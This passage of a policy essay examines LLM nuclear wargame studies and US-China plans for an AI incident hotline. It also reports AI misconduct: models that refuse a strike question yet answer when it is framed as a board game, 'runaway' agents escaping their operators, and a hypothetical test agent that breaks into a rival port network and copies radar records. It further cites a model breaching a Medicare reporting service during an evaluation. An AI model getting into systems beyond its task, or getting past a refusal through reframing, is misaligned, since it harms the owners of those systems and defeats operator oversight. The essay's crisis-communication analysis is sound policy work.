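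These percentages measure different things, since a model has many chances to use a nuclear weapon in a game but only one when answering a question. Still, the range is so wide that it makes little sense to call GPT-5.2 peaceful or warlike without describing the setting.

Lists of options also leave out tools that governments use to calm a crisis. The CSIS list had no option to send a private signal, consult an ally or ask for more information. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of questions, the models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation answers and 14 of 24 arms control answers. All 14 of those arms control answers proposed cooperation with conditions. A study that offers only threats and force can measure how often a model chooses threats, but not whether it would have chosen talks if they had been an option.

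### From players to advisers

A model in a simulation may be playing a part. Its training data contains many thrillers and strategy games in which nuclear weapons go off, but no records of a nuclear war between great powers. Touchent found that several models, particularly Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but answered when the same decision was presented as a move in a board game. Payne also had no human players for comparison, unlike Lamparth and colleagues.

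Payne's prompts may have encouraged nuclear use too. A user in nick238's forum thread on *Shall we play a game?* quotes a complaint that one prompt told the models nuclear options "could be important strategic tools". The published scenario texts give this criticism some support. The Regime Survival text mentions the nuclear taboo but adds that all options must be considered when the alternative is national annihilation.

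These objections make the 95 percent figure a poor guide to what a model would do in a real crisis, but they also raise a concern about how armed forces would use one. A staff officer who gives a model a role, a situation and a list of options has written much the same kind of prompt as Payne did. If small changes in that prompt can shift the model's choice from restraint to a nuclear strike, the officer may not know which of the two a given wording will lead the model to recommend.

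No state is known to let a language model decide on nuclear use. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that humans will keep control of that decision. Payne (2026), in *Shall we play a game?*, accepts that nobody is giving nuclear codes to ChatGPT, but points out that models are starting to support human strategists. A model used this way could do harm just by overstating a threat.

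The forecasts in Payne's tournament are closer to an intelligence adviser's work than the moves are, because advisers have to estimate what an adversary will do next. On average, Claude's forecasts missed by 85 points on the hidden scale, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. Payne doesn't compare them with a simple rule, such as predicting that the opponent will repeat its last move, so it is hard to say how much skill they show. Depending on the model, between 6 and 11 percent of forecasts fell at least 200 points below what the opponent did, the kind of error that would leave a government unprepared for an attack.

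GPT-5.2 underestimated its opponents by 43 points on average, while Gemini overestimated them by 55. Suppose Blue relied on an adviser that underestimated Red, and Red relied on one that overestimated Blue. Blue would send out its submarines without expecting much of a reaction, and Red would see them as more threatening than they were. Red's leaders were already close to their threshold for striking first, so even a small exaggeration could lead them to strike.

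## Agreements and proposals for AI incident channels

Blue and Red could correct some errors of this kind if each told the other when its software had gone wrong. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up an AI incident channel, a line for telling each other about serious events involving AI systems. They have published very little about how it will work. Their earlier talks on AI produced only one important shared commitment.

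### Geneva and Lima, 2024

At a summit in November 2023, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that their experts should discuss the risks of AI. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024. *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024) describes this as the first of these meetings. The American delegation raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese delegation objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry. They issued no joint statement, and no second round followed under Biden.

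In Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published this. They did not define human control or offer a way to verify it. Neither government was known to want a machine that could launch missiles by itself, so the statement probably changed few plans. It also does not cover the software that shapes what a president believes before deciding.

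### The wording of September 2026

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to start new AI talks at their Beijing summit in May 2026, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). The incident channel then came out of trade negotiations in New York on 20 September. *Bessent Says US Has Proposed a China-US AI Safety Notification Mechanism* (Caixin, 2026), a report in Chinese, describes it as an American proposal. US trade representative Jamieson Greer said chip export controls were not on the agenda for the AI talks. China had complained about such restrictions in Geneva, so leaving them out probably made agreement easier.

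Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the channel an emergency hotline, but said the two sides still had to start discussing its protocols. He wanted them to agree on the main risks, including runaway agents (AI systems that act on their own and escape their operators' control) and attackers who don't work for any state, according to the Hong Kong Economic Journal's *Bessent Says China and US Will Hold More AI Safety Talks in Shenzhen in Two Months*.

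The White House published its text, *Fact Sheet* (2026), late on 25 September, at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington. China's State Council published its own text the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI passages from both. These passages are only a few sentences long.

| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
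| Status of the talks | The two countries "established" them | The two sides agree on establishing them |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | The two countries agreed to establish one for "SI incidents" | They agreed to establish one for "AI incidents" |

The names differ because Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, both leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" instead. The Chinese government still used "artificial intelligence". Trump's officials seem to use "super intelligence" for the same technology. If someone later read that term in its usual, narrower sense, a drone that rammed a ship because of a software fault would not count as an incident.

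Both governments referred to a "next" exchange, so they probably counted the New York talks as the first. Neither text is evidence of a working channel, because both governments said they would establish it.

### What the two governments have not settled

The older agreements between Washington and Moscow show what details are missing.

| | American-Soviet agreements | AI incident channel |
|---|---|---|
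| Who receives a message | Offices with staff on duty at all hours (1987) | Not specified |
| What each side must report | Incidents that might lead to a nuclear explosion and a risk of war (1971); launches of long-range ballistic missiles (1988) | "Incidents", with no definition |
| How fast | Immediately (1971); at least 24 hours ahead (1988) | Not specified |
| What happens afterwards | Yearly meetings to review incidents at sea (1972) | Not specified |

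Bessent has said that each government should be able to notify the other quickly of a serious incident involving its own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). That scope would exclude one of Ruhl's main examples, in which China learns that an AI system from a laboratory in a third country is accumulating money on stock markets and trying to get into critical infrastructure. EconoTimes also cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria for reporting and responding, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

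A threshold for which incidents governments must report is hard to set. Suppose stray AI agents from one country enter foreign networks 1,000 times a year, and ten of those cases involve networks with a military use. If that country's government has to report every case, the ten that matter will be hard to find. If it has to report only cases that might lead to war, it can decide that an embarrassing one does not qualify.

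It is also unclear which channel would handle a military accident. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) describes the AI channel separately from the still unsigned memorandum on military crisis communication. A malfunctioning naval drone near Taiwan could fall under either or neither. Trade negotiators agreed on the AI channel, so its messages might first reach economic officials, who would then have to find a contact in the armed forces.

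The channel seems best suited to AI whose actions another country can see, such as entering a network or steering a boat, and less suited to decision-support systems. If Blue's software misreads a sonar trace, Blue has nothing to report until it discovers the mistake, and by then it might have bombed Red's missile batteries.

### What happened in November

In September Bessent expected senior officials to meet in Shenzhen in about two months. On 10 November he said the talks should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and that the two sides expected to compare methods of testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A week later the governments had not announced a date.

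Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November for about an hour and also had trade to discuss (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions neither the incident channel nor a separate session of the dialogue. Brookings, a research organisation in Washington, scheduled a discussion for 23 November on how the two governments were advancing the channel and the dialogue (*What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?*, 2026). By early December, neither government appears to have announced that the November exchange had taken place or that the channel was working. Officials may have met privately in Shenzhen, or the governments may count the presidents' conversation as the exchange.

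Shenzhen may have produced a broader promise about human control. Lawder and Chiacu quote two versions of it from Bessent's interview with CNBC. In one, humans should always take part in "any military decisions that SI makes". Taken literally, that might rule out the automatic guns that many warships already use against incoming missiles, depending on what counts as SI. In the other, no "major military operation" should begin without human involvement, which would allow much automation once fighting had started. Human involvement could also mean only that an officer spends two seconds accepting a target from a machine's list.

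According to Xinhua, Xi said that the two countries should ensure AI always remains under human control. Xinhua presents this as Xi's view and does not mention armed forces. Unless China confirms it, Bessent's account is weaker evidence of agreement than the statement both governments published in 2024. Trump told the other Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed global regulation that might constrain AI (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). That position is compatible with a narrow channel between two governments, but Trump may find it harder to support detailed reporting rules like those Moscow and Washington once accepted.

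### Designs for a working channel

Ruhl proposed an AI hotline two years before the governments agreed to one. Ruhl's version could be a new line or an explicit agreement to discuss AI incidents on existing lines, and it would cover civilian and military systems. In one example, an American drone loses contact with its swarm in the South China Sea, and the US military tells the Chinese military that the drone's actions are unintended.

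Ruhl also suggested an agreement modelled on the Accidents Measures Agreement of 1971. Each government would announce major training runs and new AI-enabled military systems in advance, much as the 1971 agreement required notice of some missile tests. However, a rival may never notice an unannounced training run, whereas radar can detect an unannounced missile. Ruhl noted that American companies already had to report such runs to their own government under a Biden executive order. Trump revoked that order in January 2025, so the United States would need another way to collect the information.

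Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, put regular meetings before the emergency line. They model the dialogue on the maritime safety talks between the American and Chinese militaries. Officials would first agree on what counts as an AI risk or incident, then share information routinely, write procedures for notifying each other, and consult after an incident to review what happened. A coordinating group would oversee smaller groups that included technical officials, cybersecurity specialists and people from industry.

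Godek and Elmgren argue that such talks last when meetings are regular, the subject is narrow, and both sides get something useful from them. China nevertheless cancelled the maritime talks in 2022. Godek and Elmgren would also leave accidents with physical military systems, such as drones, to existing defence channels. That would settle where to report them, but China has left calls on those channels unanswered.

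Other plans are meant for a crisis in which messages can't get through at all. CATALINK, a project of the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American non-profit, aims to build a communications system that would keep working in a conflict. Leaders of several nuclear-armed states would have simple devices for sending encrypted text. The devices would run very little software, to give hackers fewer ways in, and engineers from every country could inspect the design. Messages would travel by several routes and radio frequencies in case an attack destroyed the ordinary networks. A working system would not ensure that anyone answered, and IST's Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking.

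Rules could also prevent some incidents. Ruhl notes that a commission that advised Congress on AI suggested an agreement on autonomous systems modelled on the 1972 rules for warships. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre developed the idea in 2021 in *AI and International Stability*. They suggested that states could agree on how autonomous ships and aircraft should behave near other forces, mark them to show that no person is steering, and keep them out of some contested or crowded areas. They also proposed strict human control of nuclear launches and a ban on nuclear weapons on uncrewed platforms such as drone submarines.

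In the strait, a Blue drone boat might carry a special light and have orders to stay 500 metres from Red's ships. If it turned towards a Red destroyer, the destroyer's captain would have some reason to suspect a fault before assuming an attack. But Red could also use the rule to herd the boat away from places Red wanted to hide, and might harass it more freely because nobody was aboard. Red could check whether the boats were currently obeying the rule, but it would have to take Blue's word that they would continue to, because a software update could change a whole fleet's behaviour overnight with no visible change to the boats.

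### An AI agent in the wrong network

Suppose that on the night of the explosion a Blue company is testing an AI agent and has told it to collect figures on shipping in the strait. At 01:10 the agent finds a weak password and enters the network of a Red port authority. There it copies some maintenance records for Red's coastal radars because they mention ships. Red's analysts notice at 02:00. Their warning software had already put the chance of an attack at 55 percent, and now they see someone at a Blue address copying their radar records, as an attacker might before an air strike.

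The company notices too, stops the agent at 03:05 and calls the Blue government. In its first message to Red, Blue needs to include things Red can check, but it doesn't need to explain why the agent went wrong.

| What Blue includes | What Red can do with it |
|---|---|
| The time, a serial number and proof of who sent the message | Rule out a forgery |
| A plain statement that a company's AI agent entered the port network at 01:10 without orders from the government | Compare this with its own records |
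| The internet addresses and accounts the agent used | Find the machines it entered |
| The time the company stopped it, 03:05 | Watch whether the activity really ends |
| What Blue does not know, such as whether the agent left a program behind | Decide which machines to disconnect |
| A contact, and the time of the next message | Ask questions, and notice if Blue misses its own deadline |

Red has good reasons to doubt the message. A Blue government preparing an air strike would want those radar records and could blame a company if caught. The agent's behaviour also looks purposeful, because it did choose to copy the records. Blue could say that nobody ordered the intrusion even if that were false, but Red can check the addresses and the stopping time in its own logs. In 1967 Johnson similarly directed Kosygin to evidence that the Soviet fleet could check.

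Some invented numbers show how much this helps. Suppose Red thinks there is a 40 percent chance that Blue ordered the intrusion. If it was an accident, there is a 90 percent chance that the activity will end at the stated time. If Blue ordered it, there is a 30 percent chance that Blue will end it on time anyway, giving up its access to make the story convincing. Red should lower its estimate from 40 to 18 percent if the activity ends as promised, and raise it to 82 percent if the activity continues past the stated time.

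Blue should therefore not claim that the agent has stopped until it is sure. It could first say only that the company is trying to stop the agent, and later send the exact time it stopped. Waiting for a complete explanation would be worse, since Red may have to decide about the radars and the submarines leaving Blue's ports before Blue's engineers finish.

### When a company knows before its government

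In the invented case, the company called the government at once, but real governments have not always heard so quickly. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records, EconoTimes reports. The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September, according to Information Age's November 2026 report, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The prime minister called the breach's direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

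At least two months passed between the breach and the disclosure. The dates don't show how much of that time OpenAI took to discover the breach and how much it took to report it, but a delay that long in either step would be far too slow for Blue and Red. Australia is a close American ally and the portal held health statistics, so nobody was likely to suspect preparation for war, but a rival that found the same model in a naval supply network might have.

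A late report can also make an honest government look dishonest. If Red asks about the intrusion at 02:15, Blue's officials will truthfully say they know nothing about it. When the company admits two months later that its agent was responsible, Red will conclude that Blue lied. It would be better for Blue to say that it is asking its AI companies and will reply by a certain time. To do that, Blue needs a list of people at each company whom it can reach at night, and the law needs to require companies to report such events within hours and preserve the logs.

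Bessent has stressed the companies' own responsibility, and he blamed OpenAI's management after another runaway agent attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI tools. The threat of blame may make companies more careful, but it could also make them slower to admit an accident. Governments could reduce this problem by punishing late reports more heavily than prompt ones. Even then, a rival government might not believe that a large AI company had acted without its own government's knowledge, particularly if the company also sold software to the armed forces.

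### Objections to an incident channel

Many American officials would expect Beijing to ignore calls on this line, as it has on others. Ruhl acknowledges the problem but sees it as a reason to work harder on crisis communication. An incident notice, unlike a request for talks, can be useful even if no leader replies.

The bigger problem may be that governments stay silent, because reporting an incident means admitting a failure to a rival that might publicise it. India was slow to admit its accidental missile launch to Pakistan in 2022. The routine exchanges about small incidents that Godek and Elmgren propose might make reporting a serious one feel less like admitting failure, but nobody has tested this with AI incidents.

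A government could also use the channel to excuse real attacks, so a notice should not limit the other side's right to block the intruder, demand compensation or remain suspicious. The excuse would become less believable each time it was used. Suppose one in 50 of the foreign networks that stray agents enter has a military use. If the accidents are unrelated, three in a row would all involve military networks only about once in 125,000 times. An attacker could still use the excuse successfully once, which might be enough in a crisis, so Red should disconnect its radar records whether or not it believes Blue.

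Secrecy is a harder problem, because Blue's message would reveal something about what its companies' agents can do, and Red's questions would show which parts of the intrusion it had detected. Former American officials told Chow that AI talks give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Beijing could take that as a reason to say less. EconoTimes reports that Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests starting with limited technical information that leaves out sensitive details. Internet addresses and times fit fairly well, since they help Red find the intruder without explaining how Blue's model works.

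Red would also have no way to verify that the company had fixed its software. Even with a copy of the model, Red's engineers could not be sure that Blue would run the same version tomorrow, or that it would behave the same way in a situation they had not tested. Red could check some narrower claims, such as whether the agent's activity log had been edited. Blue could include a hash of the log, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, in its first message. If Blue later showed Red the log, Red could confirm that nobody had edited it since Blue sent the message. This would not prove that the log was complete or truthful when Blue computed the hash, so Red would still have to compare it with its own records.

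**Forged messages** could make the channel dangerous. A third party that wanted a war could send Red a false threat in Blue's name, and Blue might fear that an intruder had answered for Red. Because software can fake video and voice, a digital signature is better protection than seeing or hearing the sender. The sender computes the signature from the message and a secret key, and the receiver uses the matching public key to check that the key's owner signed the message and that nobody has changed it. Each message also needs a time and a serial number so that the receiver can detect a genuine message that someone has recorded and sent again during a later crisis.

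A signature proves only that the sender had the key, and spies can steal keys. The governments could guard against key theft by confirming urgent messages through a second route, such as an embassy officer with a sealed list of codes. The Moscow-Washington hotline used random key tapes that each country delivered through its embassy, so the two governments could encrypt messages without sharing their more secret methods. Washington and Beijing could exchange keys the same way, but they would have to do it in peacetime and practise using the keys. Neither has said publicly how its AI channel will authenticate a message.
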